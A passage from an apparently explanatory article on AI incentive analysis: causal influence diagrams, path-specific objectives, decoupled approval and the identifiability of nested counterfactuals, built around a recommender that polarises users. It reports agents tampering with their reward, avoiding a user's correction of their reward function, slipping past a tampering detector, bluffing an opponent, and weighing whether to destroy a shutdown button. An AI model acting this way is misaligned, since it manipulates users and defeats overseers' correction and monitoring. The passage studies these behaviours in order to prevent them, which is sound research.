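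Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the correct diagram under several assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that experimenters can replace each mechanism with any rule they like. The second assumption is hard to meet for a recommender, since nobody can replace the way people form opinions. The procedure can also go wrong when two agents share a goal. If a robot has the same utility as the human it helps, the procedure labels the two as a single agent.

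A trained network on its own often fails the test, because once training stops it doesn't change its policy when its actions start to have different effects. Kenton and colleagues therefore usually treat the network and its training process together as the agent. An experimenter then has to retrain the system for each changed mechanism, which is practical in a small simulation but expensive for a large model.

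The answer can also depend on whether one looks at a system's internal parts or its overall behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an actor-critic system has a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor that uses those predictions to pick actions. The critic's objective is to predict accurately. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned incentive analysis because one could reasonably draw this system with the critic as the only agent. That diagram has no instrumental control incentive on the reward or the state of the world, because neither lies on a path from the critic's prediction to the critic's utility, yet the whole system clearly picks actions to get reward.

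The mechanism test shows that the actor and the critic both adapt, so the detailed diagram should contain two agents. The single-agent definition of the incentive therefore doesn't apply to it. Kenton and colleagues also accept a coarser diagram in which one agent picks actions for reward. The expected incentives on the state and the reward appear in this coarser diagram, but someone who examined only the components could miss them.

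Even the labels "decision" and "utility" depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues consider a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct. If the graph includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out correctness instead, the thermometer becomes the utility. The team therefore has to choose the variables itself, because the test does not determine which ones to include.

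But it can expose a misleading graph, and Kenton and colleagues found one in *Agent Incentives*, which had suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. In that graph, no path runs from posts through changed opinions to the reward, so the recommender has no incentive to change opinions. But developers often train such models on past clicks. In the running example, a model trained on clicks from users whom a political post had polarised would predict 0.8 for that post, so the recommender would still show political posts.

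If political posts stopped polarising people, new data would lower the prediction to 0.4, and a retrained recommender would switch to apolitical posts. It would be adapting to how posts change people, even though the diagram has no path for this.

Everitt and colleagues had warned that the predictions must leave out the effect of changed opinions, but the diagram looks the same whether or not they leave it out. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical criteria are reliable only if no mechanism except a decision's depends on another mechanism. This seriously restricts their use in machine learning, where developers routinely build rewards from data about people. Everitt is an author of both papers, so the criticism is internal to the research programme.

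### Could designers read the graph out of the AI?

If a capable AI has to know how its environment works, designers might be able to extract a causal graph from it instead of building their own. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a theorem that supports this idea in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. The theorem assumes an agent that makes optimal decisions after a wide range of changes to its environment. The agent may know what has changed, but it can't be retrained. The changes are local interventions, which set or shift a variable without regard to the other variables, and random mixtures of these. For almost all decision problems that meet the theorem's assumptions, the agent's choices determine the causal graph of all the variables that affect its utility, along with their probabilities.

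A similar result holds for near-optimal agents. If the agent's expected utility is always within δ of the best possible, its choices determine an approximate causal model, whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. This model may omit weak arrows.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella, and carrying it is worth 1 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry. An investigator wants to know r, the chance of rain after someone seeds the clouds. She tells the agent that there is a probability q that the clouds have been seeded, and that otherwise someone has forced the weather to stay dry. The overall chance of rain is qr, so the agent takes the umbrella if qr is more than 0.5. If it switches at q = 0.625, then r = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

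The investigator then repeats the procedure for unseeded clouds. If the agent now switches at about q = 0.83, the chance of rain without seeding is 0.6. Seeding therefore makes rain more likely, so the investigator can draw an arrow from seeding to rain without observing the weather. Richens and Everitt tested a procedure of this kind on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, and showed that it could recover the causal model from the agent's choices.

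The investigator has to know the agent's utility function and the list of variables in advance, so the theorem doesn't help to decide what counts as an opinion. It also assumes that the best decision depends on the state of the environment, and that the decision doesn't affect anything else that affects the utility. Carrying an umbrella meets this last condition because it doesn't change the weather, but recommending posts doesn't meet it, because posts change users' opinions and those opinions affect what they click.

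This condition rules out every instrumental control incentive on the environment, because such an incentive requires a path from the decision through the environment to the utility. The theorem as proved therefore doesn't help with the main incentive in this literature, though it could help with response incentives. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem can be extended, since they used the condition mainly to simplify the proofs.

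*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents whose actions change the world. Each goal the agent receives is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment has finitely many states and fixed rules. The agent can see the whole state and can eventually get from any state to any other.

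Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The agent's policy then determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ that satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For example, if P is 0.5 and the agent can handle goals of 201 steps, the error is at most 0.05 for the best possible agent and at most 0.1 for one that succeeds only a quarter as often. An agent can thus fail often and still have an accurate model encoded in its policy, provided its goals are long enough.

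This proof also uses the point at which an agent switches its choice. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with an unknown probability. The investigator asks the robot to push the door 100 times and to bet, through its first action, on whether the door will open at most r times or more than r times. A good agent bets on more than r openings when r is small, and switches its bet when r reaches the median number of openings. If the robot switches at about 70, each push opens the door with a probability of about 0.7.

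Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Even so, the average error in the recovered model was low, and it shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The result is encouraging, but an environment with 20 visible states is far simpler than a user.

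They also prove that the result fails for myopic agents, which pursue only goals they must reach in a single step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely it is, so its policy reveals nothing useful about the probabilities. The theorem therefore gives no assurance that designers using methods such as MONA could extract a world model from an agent that had learned to look only one step ahead.

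Two other limits matter for incentive graphs. First, the agent must see the whole state, and a recommender never sees a user's opinions. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. Second, the recovered probabilities don't determine which way causation runs between variables at the same time step. If the state records a user's anger and polarisation once a day, the model could predict both for tomorrow without showing whether anger causes polarisation or the reverse.

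Carey, writing before the 2025 result, had two reservations about using the 2024 theorem in practice. First, real AI systems can't respond well to every possible change, so they don't always have a causal model of their environment. Second, even when a system has causal knowledge, that knowledge may be spread over thousands or millions of weights, where designers can't easily read or change it.

The 2025 method partly answers the second reservation, because it needs only the agent's choices, not its weights. But the investigator has to give the agent many specially constructed goals, and the agent has to be good at achieving them. A recommender trained only to get clicks doesn't take goals as input, so I think Carey's first reservation is harder to overcome.

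Carey also points out that designers may not need the whole model. For a path-specific objective, they could use either the agent's model of how it manipulates preferences or separate knowledge of how preferences develop naturally. But he sees less reason to expect agents to know the nested counterfactuals in the incentive definitions, because these describe situations that can never occur.

### What researchers have recovered from language models

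Researchers have recovered parts of world models from language models, mostly in games and small artificial environments. In an influential case from 2022, which Richens and Everitt discuss, Li and colleagues trained a GPT model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network formed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, so the network was using it.

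A causal model of the game includes more than a representation of the board. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) cautions that a model can predict plausible sequences without accurately learning what each action would do. Incentive analysis requires knowing the effects of actions.

*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) distinguishes two standards for language models trained to write plans. The first is whether the network internally represents which facts are true and which actions are possible. The second is behavioural: whether the model gives high probability only to sequences of valid actions. A network might hold the right information and still write invalid plans, so designers who extract a model from its internal representations would also have to check that the extracted model guides what the system does.

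A language model can also write an explicit world model. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a language model received records of actions and observations with the meaningful labels removed. In a block-stacking task, it correctly identified one field as a stack and another as the item the agent was holding. Its one systematic error was to label the marker of the agent's position as part of the scenery. In one environment, it confused the agent with the goal in most runs. Such an error would be especially damaging in an influence diagram, because every path that matters for a control incentive starts at the agent's decision.

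The same experiments show that a correct model doesn't guarantee good decisions. In the Four Rooms environment, agents with an exact model achieved a return of 0.049, when the optimum was 0.639. They fell short because they planned poorly and did not keep good track of what they couldn't see. An agent could therefore plan too poorly to act on an incentive computed from an accurate model.

Language models might instead help a team discover the graph by experiment. *ACED-Bench* (2026) tests this skill by giving a language-model agent a scientific scenario with a hidden causal model. The agent can request ordinary observations or the results of interventions, and in some cases run code, before it submits an answer. The evaluator knows the true model and can check the answer exactly. However, the benchmark supplies the names, descriptions and possible values of the variables. A team that wants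 to protect users' opinions has to choose these itself, and it probably could not intervene on opinion.

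## How can training ignore a forbidden route to reward?

Suppose the team trusts a causal graph in which political posts earn extra clicks by polarising users. The team wants to reward the recommender for clicks, but not for those extra ones. A path-specific objective does this by scoring each post as if the user's opinion had developed as it would have after a default post. Farquhar and colleagues based it on Judea Pearl's 2001 definition of the effect one variable has on another along chosen paths only.

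### Scoring an action

With the click rates from the original example, the calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a default action. Here it is the apolitical post.
2. Work out how the delicate state would develop under the default. The user would stay moderate.
3. Calculate the reward for each possible action, using that value of the delicate state. A moderate user clicks the political post with probability 0.4 and the apolitical post with probability 0.5.
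4. Train the system to choose the action with the highest score, which is the apolitical post.

In symbols, the score of an action $a$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\,],$$

where $\bar a$ is the default action and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the value that the delicate state $Z$ would have had under it. This is the same kind of nested counterfactual as in the definition of the instrumental control incentive. Strictly, the objective is this score minus the expected reward of the default action, but the subtraction is the same for every action and doesn't affect which one is best.

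The recommender has no incentive to influence opinion under this objective because its choice of post cannot change $Z_{\bar a}$. The model that the objective describes has no arrow from the post to the opinion, so no path runs from the post through the opinion to the reward. Posts still change people's opinions in the real world. Farquhar and colleagues look for incentives in the modified model because the trained policy is optimal in that model.

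When the system acts repeatedly, cutting the arrow from each action to the delicate state isn't enough. A recommender could make users more loyal, loyal users might spend more time on the platform, and that time might change their opinions. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also cut the arrows from the robust state to the delicate state. They analyse one action at a time and assume that later actions follow the policy the agent currently expects to use. The value designers fill in must not depend on anything the action affects. Surveying users after each post and filling in their answers would restore the forbidden path.

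The choice of default action matters as much as removing the path, because the proof holds for any default, including a bad one. If the default is the political post, the filled-in opinion is "polarised", and the political post scores higher, 0.8 to 0.5. The recommender then polarises everyone, even though it has no instrumental control incentive on opinion in the modified model.

### Three ways to fill in the delicate state

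Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines, which require different knowledge.

| Baseline | Value used for the delicate state | What the designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What it would have become under a trusted policy | A trusted policy, and a simulation of the whole system good enough to show the result |
| State baseline | What it would become under a chosen rule, given its present value | Knowledge of how the state tends to develop naturally |
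| Fixed state | Its value at the start or at the time of the decision | A record of that value, and reason to expect little change |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled of the three and see the other two as heuristics for designers who cannot simulate the whole system. Without a simulator, designers often cannot estimate the required values even by experiment.

The choice of baseline can change which post the recommender shows. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that if the recommender shows a moderate user the apolitical post, a friend's arguments will polarise the user by evening with probability 0.6. The user then decides whether to click.

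Under a policy baseline that always shows apolitical posts, the filled-in opinion is "polarised" with probability 0.6. The political post then scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64, which is higher than the apolitical post's 0.5, so the recommender shows the political post. A fixed state keeps the user moderate in the calculation, so the political post scores 0.4 and the recommender shows the apolitical one. With a state baseline, the recommender shows the political post if the designers put the probability of natural polarisation above 0.25.

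The policy baseline predicts the user's evening most accurately but leads to the worst outcome for anyone who wanted to stay moderate. The political post polarises every user, including the 40% whom the friend would not have persuaded, and the objective permits this side effect.

### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. If the agent takes the long path, the ice cream is worth little by the time it arrives. A person is standing on the short path beside a river, and the agent can push them out of the way and into the water.

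| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | Reward 1, and the episode ends | Reward 1, and the episode ends |
| Short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the episode ends |
| Barge | The person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges, takes the short way and gets a reward of 10. For the path-specific agent, the designers treat the person's position as the delicate state and fix it at its present value. Barging gains nothing in this calculation because the person remains on the path and the short way is still blocked. The agent therefore takes the long way and gets a reward of 1. The designers intend this lower reward, because the reward function leaves out the person's safety.

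This works only if the training method assumes the person stays on the path for the rest of the calculation. If it credited barging with the 10 points that the agent could really earn on the next step, the incentive would return.

In a second version, the agent acts at random with probability 0.1 at each step, so it sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident. On the next step, the designers fix the person's position at its present value, which is now the river, so the short way is worth 10 and the agent takes it. Its average reward rises to 1.43.

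To judge these outcomes, Farquhar and colleagues also scored the agents with a penalty of 11 for barging, which the agents never saw during training. The ordinary agent scores −1, the path-specific agent 1, and the accident-prone version 0.9. An agent that still took the long way after an accident would score below 0.9. Designers could use the penalty for training in this simple case, but not for subtle states.

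Farquhar and colleagues think designers will often want an agent to respond to accidents this way. That seems right if the agent is only choosing which way to walk, since refusing the short way would not get anyone out of the water. But most designers would want the agent to help the person first, and the objective gives it no reason to help or to be careful. With the person's position fixed on the path, barging scores the same as walking up to the blocked path and wasting a turn.

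Accidents matter more for a recommender because it makes many decisions about the same user. If the designers fix the user's opinion at its current value before each post, the recommender shows apolitical posts to a moderate user. Once that user becomes polarised for any reason, including an earlier recommendation, the political post scores 0.8 and the recommender switches to it. Fixing the opinion at its value on the day the user joined would prevent the switch, but the recommender would then ignore every genuine change of mind.

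### Earlier proposals that fit the scheme

Several earlier methods also replace the real value of some state with one that the agent's action cannot affect. Most of them address reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with whatever calculates or reports its reward. Farquhar and colleagues classify four of them as follows.

| Method | Delicate state | Value used in its place | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
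| Frozen preference model | The user's preferences | The preferences recorded at the start | Fixed state |
| Current-reward-function optimisation | The agent's reward function | The function in force now | Fixed state |
| Counterfactual reward function | The agent's reward function | The function that would exist if the agent had followed a safe policy | Policy |
| Decoupled approval | The mechanism that reports approval | Its state after a separate draw from the agent's own policy | Policy |

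The frozen preference model is the proposal from *Agent Incentives* to reward predicted clicks. The predictor is difficult to train, and the original preferences may be bad ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user, Charlie. If he starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. They call this effect "reward lock-in". They also compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences count when preferences change, and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

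Current-reward-function optimisation has a less obvious problem. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a grid in which an agent should gather diamonds but has a faulty reward function that favours rocks. The user corrects the fault if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change the function by standing on certain tiles. An ordinary agent sets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

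An agent that judges all future states by its present reward function gains nothing directly from the tiles. But if it foresees that a corrected function would make it gather diamonds later, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks, because the correction would lower its score by changing its future actions. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues prevent this by having the agent plan as though its present function would govern all its later choices. That agent neither seeks nor avoids the correction, and it gathers diamonds once the user has made it. Designers therefore have to use the present reward function to predict the agent's later behaviour as well as to calculate its reward.

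A counterfactual reward function uses the instructions an agent would have received if it had behaved differently. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write its own reward in the envelope. But if its task is to maximise the reward that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, writing in the envelope gains it nothing.

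In a small grid used to test the idea, an agent learns from its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. Reaching the money is worth 10 to a banker, reaching the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step costs 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, its reward function is an equal mixture of the two. In one case, both parents would say "doctor", so the doctor's reward function is the right one. The ordinary agent avoids asking and goes for the money, which scores 4.9 under the mixture but −0.1 under the doctor's function. The counterfactual agent uses the answer it would have received by going to its mother, so it goes straight to the stethoscope and gets 0.9.

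This protection can make an agent ignore legitimate corrections. As Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out, a user may change the reward function for a reason that would not have arisen under the safe policy, and the agent may then disregard the change. This could happen when a user wants to correct something the agent has just done.

### Decoupled approval

Decoupled approval was the first of these methods to have both a theoretical guarantee against tampering and a test with neural networks in a complex environment. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) use a supervisor who reports how good an action is, taking its long-term consequences into account. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's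 answer.

Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves an approval of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever approval the system reports on that step. If the system reports approval for the action the agent takes, tampering gets 10 and working gets 1, so the agent learns to tamper.

If the two draws are separate and the agent currently tampers half the time, the extra 10 appears on half the steps, whichever action the agent asks about. The average reward is then 1 + 5 = 6 when it asks about working and 0 + 5 = 5 when it asks about tampering. This preserves the true difference of 1, so the agent learns to work.

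The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the answer to every question. If tampering raised only the approval for tampering, answers about tampering would average 5, answers about working would average 1, and the agent would learn to tamper. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is too strong for many real settings.

Their main experiment used REALab, a simulated 3D world in which an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reported feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than a set amount.

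| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, asking about the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on rewards it could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval figures are for agents trained with policy gradients, which adjust the probability of each action directly. With Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

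Most of the improvement came before decoupling. Using approval and optimising it one step at a time cut the rate from 78% to 18%, because the agents stopped creating chances to tamper. They still threw blocks they came across while collecting apples. Decoupling then lowered the rate to that of the agent with secure rewards, which had nothing to gain from moving the blocks and presumably disturbed them by accident. The detector failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time.

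These are strong results for the task, but the supervisor was unusually good. Its approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, and a person would find it harder to judge actions the agent never took. The researchers also trained most agents only twice.

### When the default is the agent's own policy

Decoupled approval uses the agent's current policy as its own baseline. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, had already formalised a similar idea, which she credits to Chris Olah. In one of her examples, an AI can shut down at once, make ten paperclips and cause a human to press the shutdown button, or destroy the button and make nine. If nobody presses the button, the AI scores one point per paperclip. If somebody does, it scores 10 for having shut down at once and nothing for the other two actions. (Pressing the button itself is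 also possible, but never best.)

The AI must choose while ignoring its effect on the button, and no single action is stable. If it always makes ten paperclips, the human always presses the button, so shutting down would have scored more. If it always shuts down, the human never presses the button, so making paperclips would have scored more. The solution is to do each half the time, in which case both actions score 5 and destroying the button scores 4.5.

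This kind of baseline can give a recommender's users no protection. Suppose the recommender shows political posts a fraction p of the time, and the designers fill in each user's opinion from a separate draw of the same policy. The opinion is then "polarised" with probability p, so the political post scores 0.4 + 0.4p, which is higher than the apolitical post's 0.5 whenever p is above 0.25. A recommender that starts by choosing posts at random, with p = 0.5, will therefore learn to show only political posts, just like one trained on clicks.

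Decoupled approval avoids this trap under its assumption that tampering shifts every answer equally. But polarisation raises clicks on political posts and not on apolitical ones, so a default policy that stays the same throughout training is safer for opinions. Farquhar and colleagues also recommend a fixed default policy, but because the usual proofs that training converges require it.

### Later uses

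Few researchers have trained agents on path-specific objectives since 2022, and none appear to have done so directly in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent method is *MONA*, whose myopic training removes incentives to influence any later state, not just a chosen one.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies a path-specific objective to two small games. In the first, a player who is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise must defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees this choice decides whether to attack. The player gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. An ordinary agent learns to defend even when weak, so that the opponent takes it for strong. The path-specific objective ignores the effect of the player's choice on the opponent. The agent's choice then affects only the 1 point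 for acting according to its type, so it behaves honestly and retreats when weak.

In the second game, the agent knows a number from 0 to 2 and sends a signal to another player, who bets on the number. The agent usually scores when the bet is right, but occasionally it can score more by misleading the other player. All its points depend on the other player's bet, so once the objective ignores the path through that bet, every signal scores the same and the agent learns nothing.

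Sahbane and colleagues compared this with a shield, a program that checks each candidate policy for deception and rejects the deceptive ones. The shielded agent learned the best honest policy in both games, because the shield blocks only deceptive influence and allows other influence. But the shield needs a safe policy to start from and a definition of deception that a program can check. It also tests every possible situation, which is feasible in games this small but may not be in realistic ones.

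## Can the required causal effects be measured?

To train a recommender on a path-specific objective, a team needs to know how many clicks a political post would get if the user's opinion had developed as it would have after a default post. Some quantities of this kind are not identifiable, meaning that the available data and the stated assumptions don't determine them uniquely. Collecting more data of the same kind, such as by adding users to the experiments, won't help, because at least two models fit all of the data but give different answers.

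### Two worlds at once

An experimenter can show a user either the political post or the apolitical post and record what happens. A nested counterfactual takes the post from one of these worlds and the opinion from the other. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018) explain in *Graphical models for mediation analysis* that nobody can ever observe such an outcome, so any estimate of it needs an assumption that links the two worlds.

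The usual assumption is called cross-world independence. In the recommender, it means that how a user with a given opinion would respond to the political post is unrelated to the opinion that user would have had after the default post. The team can then combine two ordinary experiments. One shows users the default post and records their opinions afterwards. The other shows the political post to users whose opinions the experimenter has set. The score of action $a$ with default $\bar a$ is

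$$\sum_z \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid do(A=a, Z=z)\,]\; P(Z=z \mid do(A=\bar a)).$$

Suppose half of all users end up polarised after the default post, because of arguments with friends. With the original click rates, the political post scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

This can go wrong if a hidden trait affects both opinions and clicks. Suppose half the users are keen on politics. Keen users click the political post with probability 0.4 when moderate and 1.0 when polarised, while the others click it with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The averages are still 0.4 and 0.8, so both experiments give the same results as before. But if the keen users are exactly the ones whose friends polarise them, the correct score is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

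A team that records who is keen before it shows any posts can do the calculation separately for each group and get 0.7. But it can't be sure that it has recorded every such trait, and Steen and Vansteelandt stress that no study design can verify the independence assumption. The correction also fails if the action changes the trait, for example if the posts themselves make people keen.

### The recanting witness

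*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) works out which path-specific effects can be identified from experiments. Its example is the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. In the paper's diagram, AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, but headaches affect it only through the painkillers.

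Experiments can measure how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the painkillers they would have taken without it, but they can't measure the same effect for antibiotics. Pneumonia affects survival directly, so the antibiotics question is about a patient who has the pneumonia that comes with AZT but takes the antibiotics the same patient would have needed without AZT. The answer depends on how often the same person would get pneumonia both with and without the drug, and each patient can be observed in only one of those conditions.

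Avin and colleagues call pneumonia a "recanting witness" here, because it has to behave as if the patient took AZT along one path and as if the patient didn't along another. In general, a variable R, other than the action, is a recanting witness if the graph contains all of these:

- a permitted path from the action to R
- a permitted path from R to the outcome
- a forbidden path from R to the outcome.

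If there is a recanting witness, the graph and the results of every possible experiment are not enough to determine the path-specific effect. Without one, experiments do determine it, as long as each variable has its own independent chance factor.

Randomising the action doesn't solve this problem. Steen and Vansteelandt discuss a trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and sent 552 others a booklet of tips. Researchers wanted to know how much of the workshops' effect on depression came from people finding work. But the workshops may also raise people's confidence, which could both help them find a job and improve their mood directly. If so, confidence is a recanting witness, even though the trial assigned the workshops at random.

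In the recommender, loyalty can play the same role because it affects clicks both directly, which is permitted, and through the user's opinion, which is forbidden. The objective therefore requires both the user's loyalty after the actual post and the opinion they would have formed with the loyalty they would have had after the default post.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this happens in their general model whenever effects last longer than one time step. The robust state after the first action influences both the reward and the later delicate state, so it is a recanting witness. (Their statement of the criterion contains a stray "no" that reverses its meaning, but they apply it correctly.)

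The team could avoid the witness by forbidding fewer causal paths. Avin and colleagues show that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one defined by blocking only arrows that leave the action. For the recommender, that means blocking the arrow from posts to opinion but leaving the arrow from loyalty to opinion. Experiments could then determine the score if the chance factors are independent. However, the recommender would still have an incentive to change opinions through loyalty, a route that Farquhar and colleagues deliberately cut.

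### A coin that no experiment can see

A small example shows how much can depend on the missing information. A platform chooses between its old front page (A = 0) and a new one (A = 1). Each user then reads either the sport section (S = 0) or the music section (S = 1) and comes to prefer whichever they read, so their preference Z, which is the delicate state, equals S. The platform gets 1 point if the user reads the section they prefer, and another 0.5 for using the new page.

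What a user reads depends on a fair coin, e, which stands for everything about the user that nobody has measured. There are two possible models:

- In the no-effect model, S = e. Each user reads the same section whichever page they see.
- In the swap model, S = e XOR A. This means that S equals e under the old page and the opposite of e under the new one, so the new page sends every sport reader to music and every music reader to sport.

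Every experiment gives the same results in both models. Half the users read sport and half read music, whichever page they see. If an experimenter makes users read one section, they come to prefer it. If the experimenter sets their preference directly, half of them still read the section that matches it.

The path-specific objective uses the old page as its default. It scores the new page by combining what the user reads under the new page with the preference they would have formed under the old one. The two always match in the no-effect model, so the score is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, but they never match in the swap model, where the score is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5.

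| | No-effect model | Swap model |
|---|---|---|
| Share reading music, old page | 50% | 50% |
| Share reading music, new page | 50% | 50% |
| Actual utility, old page | 1 | 1 |
| Actual utility, new page | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Path-specific score, old page | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific score, new page | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Page the objective recommends | New | Old |

The two models therefore lead to opposite actions, and no amount of testing on users can show which model is right. Showing the same user the old page on Monday and the new page on Tuesday would settle this only if we also assumed that the coin stayed the same overnight.

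The proof by Avin and colleagues uses a similar pair of models, in which a treatment lowers the chance of a condition from two thirds to one third. In one model, the treatment changes every person's condition, curing some and harming others. In the other, it cures a third of people and does not affect the rest. A trial would show the same average effect in both models.

### Simulating the users

The simplest solution is to calculate the score in a simulator. The program can save the result of the coin flip, simulate a user with the old page, and then simulate the same user with the new page and the same coin flip. Farquhar and colleagues compute their objective in simulation, and note that the independence assumptions it needs can hold there by construction.

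Simulating both actions works well when the delicate state is software. If an agent might tamper with the code that calculates its reward, designers can copy that code and run it under both actions. When the delicate state belongs to people, the result describes simulated users, and real users may respond differently. A team could build one simulator on the no-effect model and another on the swap model, and both would match the experimental data in every comparison, so a simulator that predicts averages perfectly can still give the wrong path-specific score.

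### Assuming more about people

A team could instead make assumptions about how each person's behaviour in one world relates to their behaviour in the other. The structural causal influence models in this literature already make some assumptions of this kind, because they give every variable an independent chance factor. Steen and Vansteelandt contrast such models with more cautious ones, developed by the statistician James Robins, that make only assumptions that experiments could in principle test. In those models, nested counterfactuals are generally not identifiable even without a recanting witness.

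Independent chance factors don't settle the front-page example, where the same coin determines what a user reads under both pages. The team would need a further assumption about how the two are related, and the score depends on which one it makes:

- If the new page never moves anyone from music to sport, it can't move anyone from sport to music either, because the averages stay the same. The new page scores 1.5.
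- If what a user reads under one page is unrelated to what they would read under the other, the two match half the time. The new page scores 1, the same as the old one.
- If the new page reverses everyone's choice, it scores 0.5.

Many real influences move people in both directions. A heated political post, for example, might win over one reader and alienate another. This counts against the first assumption, even though it may seem the most natural.

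The form of the reward can also make the effects easier to measure. Avin and colleagues note that path-specific effects are identifiable in linear models even with a recanting witness. If the platform got separate points for what people read and for what they prefer, and added them up, it would need only the average of each, which experiments can measure. The difficulty in the example comes from rewarding a match between the two. For the recommender, loyalty would be less of a problem if it raised the click rate by the same amount for moderate and polarised users. A team can test this by experiment if it can set both loyalty and opinion.

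Sometimes nobody can measure the witness. Wu, Bai and Cui (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, replace it with two proxies, which are measured variables that carry information about it. For loyalty, these might be a survey answer and the length of a user's visits. The proxies must be detailed enough, which for discrete variables requires each proxy to have at least as many distinct values as the witness. They must also meet conditions on which variables affect which others. For example, once the team knows a user's loyalty and the post, one of the proxies must provide no further information about the user's opinion or clicks.

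Wu and colleagues derive three formulas for the effect, and an estimator that needs only one of several sets of statistical models to be correct. But they identify only the effect along the path that bypasses the witness, which here runs from the post to opinion to clicks. The effect along the problematic path through loyalty remains unidentified. They also still assume cross-world independence, so their method handles missing measurements but doesn't solve the problem of the two worlds.

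### Settling for a range

If the team doesn't want to make these assumptions, it can calculate the lowest and highest scores that fit the data. Farquhar and colleagues mention this option but don't develop it. In the front-page example, let q be the share of users who would read the same section under both pages. The new page scores q + 0.5. The experiments fit any q from 0 to 1, so the new page could score anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. The old page scores 1, so the team still can't tell which page scores higher.

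The range is narrower when most people behave alike. If 90% of users read music under each page, at most 20% could have switched, because no more than 10% read sport under each. The new page then scores between 1.3 and 1.5, and the objective recommends it whatever the coin does.

Knowing more about the users also narrows the range of possible scores. Suppose half the users read music overall, but under the old page 90% of young users and 10% of older users do. If the new page leaves these shares unchanged, at least 80% of users in each group read the same section under both pages, and the new page again scores at least 1.3. If the new page reverses the shares, at most 20% read the same section under both, and it scores at most 0.7. A platform with years of data about each user may therefore get much narrower ranges than a medical trial could, although it would have to collect and use more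 personal data to protect people from manipulation.

A team could make the system cautious by letting it show a post other than the default only when that post's lowest possible score is higher than the default's. If the ranges of possible scores are wide, however, the recommender would rarely show anything except the default post.

### Changing the question

Statisticians have also replaced the unidentifiable effect with a similar one that experiments can determine. Iván Díaz proposed one such effect, called a "recanting twin", in 2023. The original definition needs the same person's value of the witness in both worlds. The new one uses that person's value in one world and a random draw from comparable people in the other. Experiments can supply both values because the two no longer have to come from the same person.

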